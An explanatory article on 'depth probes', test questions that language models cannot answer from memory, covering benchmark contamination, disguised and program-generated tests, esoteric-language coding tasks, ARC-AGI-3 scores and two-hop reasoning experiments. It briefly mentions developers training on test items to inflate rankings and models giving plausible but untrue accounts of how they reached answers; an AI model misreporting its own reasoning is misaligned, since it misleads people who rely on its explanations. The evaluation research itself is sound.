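# Depth probes for language models: testing synthesis, moral reasoning and self-understanding rather than recall

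## Recall, reasoning and what a depth probe tests

A depth probe is a test question that a language model cannot answer well by copying something it has stored. To answer well, the model must combine separate facts, weigh moral reasons or correctly describe its own workings. On most tests of language models, the mark does not show whether the model remembered the answer or worked it out.

### Training and testing a language model

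Developers usually build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) puts the total for one small open model, OLMo-2 1B, at about 2.2 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller and more selective set, such as sample conversations, answers that people have rated and problems with checkable solutions, and turns the base model into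 an assistant that follows instructions. Many assistants also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. MMLU has thousands of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval has short programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, answers or close variants appear in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several causes. Web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that walk through the problems. Fine-tuning sets include benchmark-like questions. Some developers also include test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rankings.

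Rewording a test item does not prevent contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. The usual filters miss such items because they search for matching strings of words. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondBench*, report that models scoring above 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, score only about 50% on new problems that a program generates. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the generated problems range from simple sums to Sudoku and graph colouring, and some are harder than those in GSM8K.

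### From recall to self-understanding

Recall means producing a fact or passage that was in the training text. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give the example of an MMLU question whose answer is "appeal to ignorance", the name for the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. A person who had never met the term could not derive it from the question. They distinguish this near-exact reproduction from looser association, as when a model links "where the people were" to "populated areas" and picks the right option without any intermediate step. They describe reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts for a connection, in which the number of steps depends on the problem.

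Calculation means applying a known procedure to given values. The result may not appear in the training text, but the procedure does, usually many times.

Synthesis means combining several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states on its own. *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (Bloom and colleagues, 1956) used the word more broadly, for putting parts together into a whole, such as a student's original essay.

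The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* defines moral reasoning as practical reasoning, by one person or several, about what one morally ought to do. A model can give an acceptable verdict, which is the last step of this reasoning, without having done any of the earlier steps. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) therefore distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is the ability to produce them for morally appropriate reasons.

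Self-understanding is a model's ability to report correctly what it knows, how it will behave and how it arrived at an answer. Reciting how language models work in general does not count, because textbooks explain that.

### The definition

A question is a depth probe for a given model when it meets three conditions:

1. No stored answer exists. Neither the training text nor anything the model can search during the test contains the answer or a near copy of it.
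2. The materials for a good answer are within the model's reach, whether in the prompt, in the training text or, for questions about the model, in its own internal states.
3. The quality of the answer depends on what the model does with those materials.

The materials must be in reach because otherwise any unanswerable question would qualify. For example, nobody recorded what a particular medieval ferryman ate on a particular morning, so a correct guess would show nothing about the model's abilities. The last condition excludes routine calculation, where the procedure determines the answer and the only possible errors are in carrying it out. The boundary between calculation and synthesis is not sharp, since most of the work in a difficult mathematical proof is finding the route, which is more like synthesis than long division. Both also depend on recall, because a model that remembered no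 facts would have nothing to combine.

"Depth probe" is a descriptive phrase, not a settled term, and no well-known benchmark uses the name. A depth probe tests what a model can do with a question. It differs from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Reblitz-Richardson fed a model pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", recorded the activations, and trained classifiers to tell the morally loaded sentence from the neutral one. The classifiers reached about 95% accuracy within the first 4,000 steps of the model's pretraining. The model answered no questions, and Reblitz-Richardson takes the early success to measure how soon loaded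 words become separable from neutral ones, which is far from moral judgement. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

### A worked example: the harbour charter

Suppose an examiner invents a port, writes a charter for it, publishes it nowhere and puts it in the prompt:

1. The harbourmaster shuts the sea gate at sunset and opens it at sunrise.
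2. A vessel pays 2 crowns a night for each metre of its length, and half that rate after the tenth night.
3. Local fishing crews sell their catch at the north quay, inside the gate, and nowhere else.
4. In a storm the gate stays shut, to keep the swell off the moored boats.
5. No vessel that owes fees may enter until its owner has paid.

Suppose we also have a pure lookup system, a program that can find and copy any passage from the prompt or a model's training text but can do nothing else.

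Asked "When does the harbourmaster shut the gate?", the lookup system copies "at sunset" from the charter in the prompt and earns full marks. If the charter had been in the training text instead of the prompt, answering would require recall rather than copying, and the lookup system would do equally well.

*What does a 12-metre boat owe after 14 nights?* Ten nights at 24 crowns come to 240 and four more at 12 come to 48, for a total of 288. The lookup system can find the rate, and perhaps a similar worked example on a school website, but it cannot calculate the total. The question therefore requires more than lookup, but it is not a depth probe, because a pocket calculator can do the sum.

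*Who suffers most under this charter from falling behind on fees?* Fishing crews do, because they may sell only inside the gate and their debt keeps them outside it. A crew without savings therefore loses the income it needs to pay its debt, while a cargo ship in debt can unload at another port. No clause states this conclusion, which follows from combining the rule on fish sales with the rule on debts. The lookup system could return either rule, or a passage about debtors' prisons, but the reader would still have to connect the two rules.

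*In a storm, a fishing boat with four people aboard and two months of unpaid fees asks to come in. Families are asleep on boats moored inside. Should the harbourmaster open the gate?* A good answer sets the debt aside, because unpaid fees are no reason to let people drown. It considers the danger that swell coming through the gate would pose to the families, who have no part in the matter. It also asks for facts missing from the scenario: how high the sea is, whether there is time to get the families ashore, and whether a lifeboat could reach the crew. The lookup system can quote the storm rule, which gives "no", or a general passage on the duty to rescue, which gives "yes". Either might match the examiner's own verdict, so an examiner who marks only the verdict could give it full credit. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes recognising gaps in the information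 as a dimension of moral competence, and criticises existing tests for mostly giving the model a scenario with its moral features already pointed out.

*How did you reach your answer about the fishing crews?* The charter does not contain the answer to this question. The training text is full of people explaining how they solved something, and a sentence like "I compared the clauses and saw that two of them conflict" fits almost any question of this kind. The lookup system can therefore produce a plausible answer, but it would be true only by luck, because the truth depends on what happened inside the model on that occasion. A chain of thought does not settle the matter, because it is also text from the model and may leave out what produced the answer. The examiner can do a limited check from outside. If the model's explanation is that it used the rule about debts, but deleting that rule leaves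 its answer unchanged, the explanation is doubtful. This is the only one of the five questions for which it is uncertain whether the model can get the information it needs, because it may have no usable access to its own processing.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model answers the storm question superbly. It writes that life comes before property, that rules exist for the people they protect, and that seafarers have always owed one another rescue. Suppose also that its training data included a textbook on the law of the sea with nearly the same paragraphs. Then the storm question was not a depth probe for this model, however good the prose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this difficulty, called the facsimile problem, as one of three that Haas and colleagues raise about testing moral competence. The problem is that an assessor cannot easily tell from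 the answer alone whether a model reasoned about a moral problem or reproduced patterns in its training data.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives a useful account of what the memorised argument lacks. She treats understanding why a moral claim *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, as a set of abilities. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation of *p*, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion *p* from *q*, and supply *q* when given *p*. She can also draw the conclusion *p′* from *q′*, and supply *q′* when given *p′*, where these are similar but not identical to the original pair. A memorised argument covers *p* and *q* but not *p′* and *q′*. Suppose the boat is instead anchored safely behind a headland, and its crew merely wants a dry bed. The families inside now have the stronger claim and the gate should stay shut, so a model that repeats its paragraphs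 on rescue gets the case wrong. Hills acknowledges that many philosophers think understanding why something is true is just knowing why it is true. An examiner doesn't need to settle that dispute to use the changed case to tell the two models apart.

A model that recalls an argument from a textbook still deserves some credit, because picking the right stored argument out of many thousands takes some work. But one good answer isn't enough to tell how much work the model did.

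In the opposite hard case, a model reasons its way to an answer that another model could simply recall. Suppose the question is how long it is from one high tide to the next. Any guide to tides gives the figure, about 12 hours 25 minutes, but a model could also work it out. New moon to new moon takes about 29.5 days, so the Moon crosses the sky roughly 50 minutes later each day, and there are two high tides in that longer day of 24 hours 50 minutes. A model that found this derivation without having met it before would have reasoned well. The question is still not a depth probe, because a model that copied the figure from a tide guide would give the same answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports a real example of this ambiguity. On a multilingual set of school arithmetic problems, models sometimes gave the correct answer with none of the written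 reasoning in front of them, which could result from either hidden computation or a memorised solution.

An examiner can make the tide question harder to answer from recall by asking about a Moon that takes ten days from one new moon to the next. The gap between high tides would then be 13 hours 20 minutes, so the familiar figure is no use. But a model that can recall the derivation only has to do the calculation.

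### Depth depends on the training history

The original tide question, unchanged, would be a depth probe for a model whose training text covered the Moon's orbit and the cause of tides but gave no tide times. Bloom and colleagues described the same problem in classrooms. Two students solve an algebra problem, one by remembering the identical problem from class and the other by applying general principles, and we can only tell them apart by knowing how the problem relates to what each student has done before. Bloom and colleagues concluded that nobody can classify a test item without knowing, or at least assuming, what lessons came before it. One of their examples is a multiple-choice item on what happens to work as inventions multiply and society grows more complex. They classify it as knowledge, the simplest category, because they assume the class has already studied specialisation.

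How much reasoning a question demands of a language model depends on how much similar material the model has seen. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school arithmetic problems, for which the next problem may demand real multi-step reasoning, with one that has seen 10,000 and may only need to recognise a familiar pattern. Srivastava and colleagues also found that familiarity helps. They fine-tuned five models on generated problems and tested them on new ones, with no problem appearing in both sets. Scores rose by 27 to 38% on the easy and medium problems and by 10 to 15% on the hard ones. They reasonably interpret the small gain on hard problems as resistance to contamination, but the larger gains came from practice on the type of problem, since the models had no stored answers to the test problems. By the same reasoning, the harbour question about debt is shallower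 for a model that has read a lot about debtors' prisons, where inmates could not earn what they owed, than for one that has to find the trap unaided.

The test conditions also matter. Angulo and colleagues describe a benchmark score as a joint property of the model and its circumstances, including the software that runs the test and the model's prior exposure. A model with tools can find the answer during the test, in a leftover file or on the web, so a question that it once couldn't answer by lookup can become one that it can. When developers keep the training data private, outsiders often cannot establish what the model had seen, and Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators then record "unknown". Calling a question deep is therefore a claim about one model under stated conditions, and it usually carries some uncertainty.

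The claim also holds only for a time. If the examiner posts the harbour charter online with model answers, a model later trained on that page can copy the point about the fishing crews, and the storm question loses most of its value. The question about how the model reached its answer keeps more of its value, because no web page can contain a true account of a computation that has not yet happened. A page can still make it easier for the model to write a convincing false account.

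## Questions that cannot be answered by lookup

The lookup system in the harbour example is a weak version of a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block's machine can hold a whole conversation from stored replies. He used it to argue against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block intended his machine to meet the definition while plainly having no intelligence.

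### Block's machine

His argument has four premises:

1. A conversation that fits into an hour of typing is a string of sentences. English has a finite number of words, so the number of such strings is finite too.
2. A very large team with enough time could list every string in which one party's contributions are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could converse from this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth.
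4. A machine that only searches a list is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun.

If Block's premises hold, sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals that it is not intelligent.

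One objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences then has (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible forms, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. OLMo-2 1B's pretraining text has 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> tokens, so it could hold no more than that many entries, even if every token were a complete entry. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

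An examiner tests real models, which have physical limits. If the examiner draws questions at random from a space far larger than any table that could physically exist, and the answers vary from question to question, a model cannot get a high score by using a table of exact questions and answers.

Having too many possible questions to store doesn't rule out a simple shortcut. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but a program can tell whether any of them is even by checking the last digit. Block also describes ways to shrink his table of conversations, such as storing them as a branching tree or keeping to the 850 words of Basic English. He suggests combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with some tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which spotted keywords such as "father" and returned a stock reply. The table would still eventually grow too large, but these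 savings may be enough for a machine that only has to do as well as an ordinary, distractible person. A language model could likewise combine some stored answers with a larger stock of reusable patterns, so the examiner has to consider which parts of a question and its solution the model might have stored.

### Four levels of leakage

Take the harbour question about what a 12-metre boat owes after 14 nights. Material that helps with it could leak into the training text at four levels:

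- **Exact item:** the same question, word for word, with the answer of 288 crowns.
- **Paraphrase:** "A vessel twelve metres long has been moored for a fortnight. What is its bill?"
- **Template:** the same question about a 15-metre boat and 20 nights.
- **Solution method:** a lesson on any charge that drops after a certain point, such as a hotel's weekly discount.

If a test question or a paraphrase of it leaks into the training data, the model is given the answer. If only the question's template leaks, the model is given the steps but still has to do new arithmetic. If only the method leaks, the model has to notice that the method applies. Srivastava and colleagues leaked both the template and the method when they fine-tuned models on generated problems.

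When exact test questions leak into training data, the effect on scores can be modest. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a comparison between GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and GSM1k, a new set written in the same style. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set. But both sets contain school arithmetic, so the comparison can't measure how much the models relied on familiar templates and methods.

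### Generating problems by program

One way to keep a question out of the training text is to create it at the time of the test. Srivastava and colleagues did this in BeyondBench, which has 44 tasks in 117 variations. Their program works as follows:

1. It picks the parameters of a problem, such as the length of a list. It keeps the problem small enough for a full answer to fit within 85% of the model's output limit. For example, a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves at about 12 tokens each, so eight discs need about 3,060 tokens.
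2. It builds a problem from the parameters and a random seed, which is a number that fixes the program's random choices.
3. A solver, which is an ordinary search program, finds all the valid solutions. The program discards a problem with no solution and accepts any of the solutions when there are several.
4. It sends the problem to the model, extracts the answer and checks it against the solver's list.

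Every task has more than 10<sup>15</sup> possible problems. If a training corpus contained 10<sup>12</sup> of them, the chance that a randomly drawn problem was in the corpus would be less than one in a thousand.

This guarantee covers only exact matches. Summing a list of numbers that nobody has summed before is a new question, but it is still routine calculation and so not a depth probe. The harder tasks also have well-known solution methods. Srivastava and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 56.21% on the hard tasks. Its training data surely included explanations of Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, so it probably made many of its errors while carrying out a long procedure.

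The guarantee also depends on a random draw that the model's developer can't predict. Srivastava and colleagues used one seed, 42, in all their experiments so that others could reproduce them. Since their code is public, a developer could presumably generate the same problems and train on them. An examiner who wants the one-in-a-thousand bound should choose a new seed and keep it private until the test is over.

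### Disguising known problems

A program can easily vary the numbers in an arithmetic problem, but experts take a long time to write good puzzles about language. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore disguises existing ones, using 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new examples. The disguise is needed because a language model may already know the language. GPT-5 can translate Welsh, for example, so it can answer a puzzle about Welsh without working out the rules.

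Experts in these competitions first removed the names of languages and places. For each problem, they then wrote rules about which letters could be swapped without damaging its logic. This takes expertise because of patterns like the one in Turkish, where the form of the suffix meaning "without" depends on the word's last vowel. The suffix is *-sız* after *a* or *ı*, *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, and *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*.

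*Ev* (house) therefore gives *evsiz* (homeless), and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz* (without salt). Suppose we swap e with o, i with u and t with z, and change v to k and s to m. The pairs become *ok*/*okmut* and *zit*/*zitmit*. They no longer look Turkish, but the vowels still pair up the same way and a careful solver can find the rule. If we had replaced the vowels at random, the rule would have been much harder, perhaps impossible, to find.

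The experts left unchanged any loanwords that a solver might use as clues, along with the names of people, deities and sacred places. A program then generated up to six substitutions for each problem and applied them to both the questions and the answers. Including the originals, there were 1,203 questions with 6,995 parts. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

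The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the disguised ones. Khouja and colleagues also removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, to see how much a model could score without solving them. OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on the originals, against 0.02 on the disguised versions. It correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, for example, although nothing in the prompt showed how.

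Memorised answers don't explain the whole drop in scores. The researchers obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before anyone had published them online, and scores on these fell by a similar amount when the problems were disguised. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, so they were probably drawing on their knowledge of the languages. The disguise blocks much of that knowledge, but models can still use what they know about general linguistics. A model that has read about vowel harmony, the pattern in the Turkish example, can look for it in any spelling.

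### Replacing the right option

Multiple-choice tests allow an easier change. *None of the Others* (2025) reports the effect of replacing the correct option with "none of the others", which then becomes the correct answer. Suppose a question asks which gas makes up most of the air, and the options are oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide. Once "nitrogen" is replaced, a model that has only learned to associate the question with that word can't find it among the options, and a model that picks the most plausible option will probably choose oxygen.

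Average scores fell by 57% on MMLU and by 50% on a private set of questions. The private questions were much less likely to be in the training text, so the larger fall on MMLU is consistent with contamination. But the two figures are close, so most of the fall must have some other cause. Models may have learned that "none of the others" is rarely right, or they may be better at spotting a good answer than at ruling out three bad ones.

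The method also does little to stop a model from using a stored fact, although it does prevent the model from matching a stored option. A model that has firmly memorized nitrogen as the answer can choose "none of the others" because nitrogen is not listed. This takes one extra inference, but the score still rests on recall.

### Rare domains

An examiner can also move a familiar task into a setting that few people write about. Sharma and Chopra chose five esoteric programming languages, invented mainly as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight commands, which act on a tape of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. A Shakespeare program reads like a play. Befunge-98 programs can run in several directions across a grid, and Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions. In principle, all five can express any program that Python can.

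The test has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. The model receives the documentation for the language and a description of the problem, and writes a program. The examiner runs the program on six hidden test cases and gives credit only if it passes them all.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It was allowed up to five attempts at each problem, with error messages in between. No model solved any problem above the easiest level, or any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

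The guarantee depends on the languages being rare. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 projects labeled Python, 2,028 labeled Brainfuck, and between 11 and 125 for each of the other languages. Developers also have little commercial reason to train models on the rare languages. The counts are only a proxy for the training text, which outsiders cannot see, and Sharma and Chopra expect the protection to weaken over time. They plan to write at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting in November 2026.

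A model has seen the test's algorithms, such as the factorial function and the Caesar cipher, many times in Python, so it may remember exactly what each program should do. The test therefore measures whether the model can express a known method in an unfamiliar language, which is narrower than Sharma and Chopra's phrase "genuine reasoning" suggests.

### Questions written after the training cutoff

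A model's training text ends at its training cutoff. If the examiner writes a question about later events or research, the model cannot have stored that exact question in pretraining. Block considered a similar objection to his machine, that the judge could ask about the latest news from the Middle East, which a table recorded last year would not cover. He replied that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could update the table periodically. Developers do update language models, and some of these questions then fall before the new cutoff.

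A recently written question may still ask about old material. For example, a paper from last month may apply a method from 1950, and a question about that method can be answered from older sources. A model's stated cutoff may also apply only to pretraining, and fine-tuning may have added later material. A model with web access can also search for the answer.

*Beyond Memorization* (Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) tested several models on multi-step questions generated from research papers that appeared before and after the models' training cutoffs. If the models had relied on having seen the papers, they should have scored lower on questions from the later ones. Their scores did not drop significantly, whereas earlier studies that took questions directly from public sources had found a drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that turning a paper into a multi-step problem makes memorisation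 less useful. This is plausible, but scores would also stay level if the models solved both sets of questions with standard methods from older textbooks.

### Which method blocks which leak

The table gives the protection that each method offers while its questions remain private and the model has no search tool.

| Method | Exact item | Paraphrase | Template | Solution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
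| Generating problems by program | Blocks, with a new seed | Blocks | Does not block | Does not block |
| Disguising known problems | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks in part | Does not block |
| "None of the others" | Blocks in part | Blocks in part | Does not block | Does not block |
| Rare domains | Very likely blocks | Very likely blocks | Blocks in part | Does not block |
| Writing after the cutoff | Blocks | Only if the content is new too | Does not block | Does not block |

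Disguising a puzzle keeps the model from applying a template, partly because the model can't use its stored vocabulary, though it may still recognise the type of puzzle. In a rare domain, the model may remember a Python program for the task but has to rebuild it from different parts.

None of the techniques in the table prevents a model from already knowing the method for solving a question, and it's hard to see how one could without making the question unanswerable, since a solver has to start from something. A question whose solution method has leaked can therefore still serve as a depth probe, though a shallower one. An examiner who controls the training has more options, such as teaching a model invented facts by fine-tuning, or using a vintage model, which is trained only on text written up to a chosen historical date.

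### Whether a disguise only makes the question harder

A model may score lower on a disguised question because the disguise makes the question more awkward to work through, not because it removes a shortcut. Someone who can add up a column of figures will make more mistakes if the figures are in Roman numerals, but that doesn't show that she had memorised the original sum. An examiner who compares familiar and unfamiliar versions needs to show that the unfamiliar one isn't just more awkward.

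To measure how much the awkward spelling affects people, Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 participants one of six fairly easy problems, in either its original or its disguised form. Scores were 5.70% lower on the disguised problems. Models dropped 8.6% on average on the same six, but reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, dropped only 5.8%. The disguise therefore lowered reasoning models' scores about as much as people's on these problems, and unfamiliar spelling could account for the whole drop. The best models' scores fell more on the full set, from 0.59 to 0.48, but that set includes much harder problems that the participants didn't attempt.

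The researchers also considered a difficulty that only models would have. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, works with common strings of letters, and so it may cut a disguised word into unhelpful fragments. They tested this on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, by separating the letters in two ways:

| Version | Standard tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per letter |
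|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Disguised | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Neither change raised the scores, and Khouja and colleagues take this as evidence against tokenisation as the cause. But with dashes, the gap between the two versions shrinks from 0.037 to 0.006, so good tokens may have helped make the originals easier. The dashes may instead have hidden familiar words, much as the disguise does. Every score is below 9%, so the experiment provides little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

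The differences between languages are better evidence. Averaged across the models, scores fell by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and by 0.57 on the Italian one, while some substitutions in Navajo and in Tadaksahak, a language of the Sahara, raised scores. On the two hardest levels, scores fell more for languages with more speakers. A model that already knows Italian can't use that knowledge when it doesn't recognise the language, whereas odd spelling alone would give little reason for a larger fall in Italian than in a language with few speakers. Together with GPT-4o's Welsh translation, this is good evidence that stored knowledge contributed to the original scores. The size of that contribution is uncertain, especially for reasoning models.

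The objection is stronger against the esoteric languages. The perfect Python scores show that the problems themselves are not too hard, but Brainfuck is awkward for anyone to use, and Sharma and Chopra agree that its designer intended this. They reply that difficulty alone does not push scores down to a few per cent, since models have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on known algorithms. They also point out that models do well in somewhat less common languages such as Rust. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because Olympiad problems are difficult in a different way and Rust, though rarer than Python, is much easier to use than Brainfuck.

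Their project counts don't fit the scarcity explanation very well either. They describe Befunge-98 as one of the better-resourced languages and Whitespace as one of the scarcest, yet they found 86 projects for Befunge-98 and 125 for Whitespace. Models did best in Befunge-98 and scored zero in Whitespace. A few models also solved a problem or two in Shakespeare, which had only 11 projects. The form of the language seems to matter at least as much as its rarity.

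Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they have not proved the cause of the low scores. They propose the right experiment, which is to invent a small language, train models on different amounts of it and compare it with another language of equal complexity. Until someone runs it, the scores show that models struggled with these languages under these conditions, but not why they struggled.

### How long a new test stays hard

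ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer than most tests to hiding the method as well as the answer. It puts a model into small, game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to find out by trial what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

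The test went from nearly impossible to mostly solved in about six months, even though the foundation did not publish the environments it used for scoring. We can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on similar games, which would be leakage of the template. Either way, keeping an answer secret does not guarantee that the question will stay hard.

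The two September scores came from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It writes the prompt, passes the model's actions to the game, returns the results and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input. The last task matters in a long game because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the harness drops the early moves, the model may have to rediscover rules it had already worked out. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing this text. The standard figure is fairer for comparing models, while the higher one is more useful for judging what the model can do with the best available support.

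Tools are also part of the harness. Srivastava and colleagues report that without tools, overall accuracy on BeyondBench fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. A model that can run code can use a program to do a long calculation, and the score then reflects whether the model chose and wrote the right program.

In the original tests on esoteric programming languages, models could not run code themselves. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six models a harness with files, a command line and the means to test their programs before submitting them. They used four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%, where it had previously scored no higher than 11.2% in any of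 these languages. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached only 11.3% with the harness.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, and corrected those programs until the output worked. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, scores fell sharply. Written advice on the strategy barely helped weaker models, but Python helper code from Claude Opus 4.6, which contained no solutions, greatly helped two of the three that received it.

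Sharma and Chopra had called the low scores in the first study a real capability ceiling. The second study shows that, for the strongest models, the ceiling applied only without tools. These models had not looked up the answers, and turning an unfamiliar language into a Python problem was resourceful. But programming in Brainfuck directly is a different ability, and an examiner who saw only the 99.7% score would not know which ability the model had used.

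## Synthesis of facts learned separately

An examiner who can train a model can invent two facts, teach them to the model in separate documents and ask a question that needs both, instead of guessing what the model has stored. Suppose one document states that Russ is married to Hay, and another states that Hay was born in a city called Showing. If the examiner asks where Russ's spouse was born, which no document states, the model has to connect Russ to Hay and Hay to Showing.

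This is the smallest form of synthesis. Researchers call it a two-hop question because each fact is one hop, and they call Hay the bridge entity because only Hay appears in both facts. The question helps the model by naming the two links, marriage and birthplace. In the harbour question about who suffers most from unpaid fees, the model had to notice without such help that the rule on fish sales mattered.

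### With written steps or at once

A model that uses a chain of thought can write "Russ is married to Hay" before it answers. It can then read that sentence and only has to recall where Hay was born. A model that has to answer at once must give "Showing" as its first word. It produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers from lowest to highest, so it has to find Hay and then use Hay to find Showing within that pass.

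Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning appears neither in the prompt nor in what the model has written. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in Taylor Swift's birth year. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts internally. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989, the reasoning is in context. To guard against memorised answers, researchers look for combinations of facts that nobody is likely to have written down.

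These questions are also closed-book. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) contrasts them with tasks in which the model searches a collection of documents for evidence, usually with no limit on how long it can search and reason.

An answer that combines facts in written steps still counts as synthesis, because a depth probe does not require the model to combine them without writing anything out. Written steps do make the task easier, because they turn one hard question into two recall questions.

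### An experiment with invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran this test with 693 invented triplets like Russ, Hay and Showing. They fine-tuned four models, all of them now old: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For each triplet they wrote a question about the marriage, a question about the birthplace, and the two-hop question with two versions of the answer, one with written steps and one without. They then divided the triplets:

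- **450 demonstrated triplets.** The models trained on all four items, so they saw many examples of two-hop questions with correct answers.
- **243 held-out triplets.** The models trained only on the two single facts. The researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

Each item appeared in 30 wordings, because a model that sees a fact in only one wording may memorise the sentence without learning the fact. The demonstrated triplets supplied 450 × 4 × 30 = 54,000 training examples and the held-out triplets supplied 243 × 2 × 30 = 14,580, or 68,580 in total.

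After training, the models recalled the single facts perfectly. They answered the held-out two-hop questions with good accuracy when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The recall test reused the training questions, so the models could have achieved perfect recall by memorising sentences. Their success when they wrote out the steps is better evidence that they had learned the facts, because they had to use both facts in answers that were not in the training data.

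The two open models, Llama and Qwen, did not come close to the correct answers either. Throughout training, their loss was about the same for correct answers as for answers shuffled between questions. Loss is higher when a model assigns an answer a lower probability, so a model that often ranked Showing as its second choice would have had a lower loss on "Showing" than on a city taken from another question.

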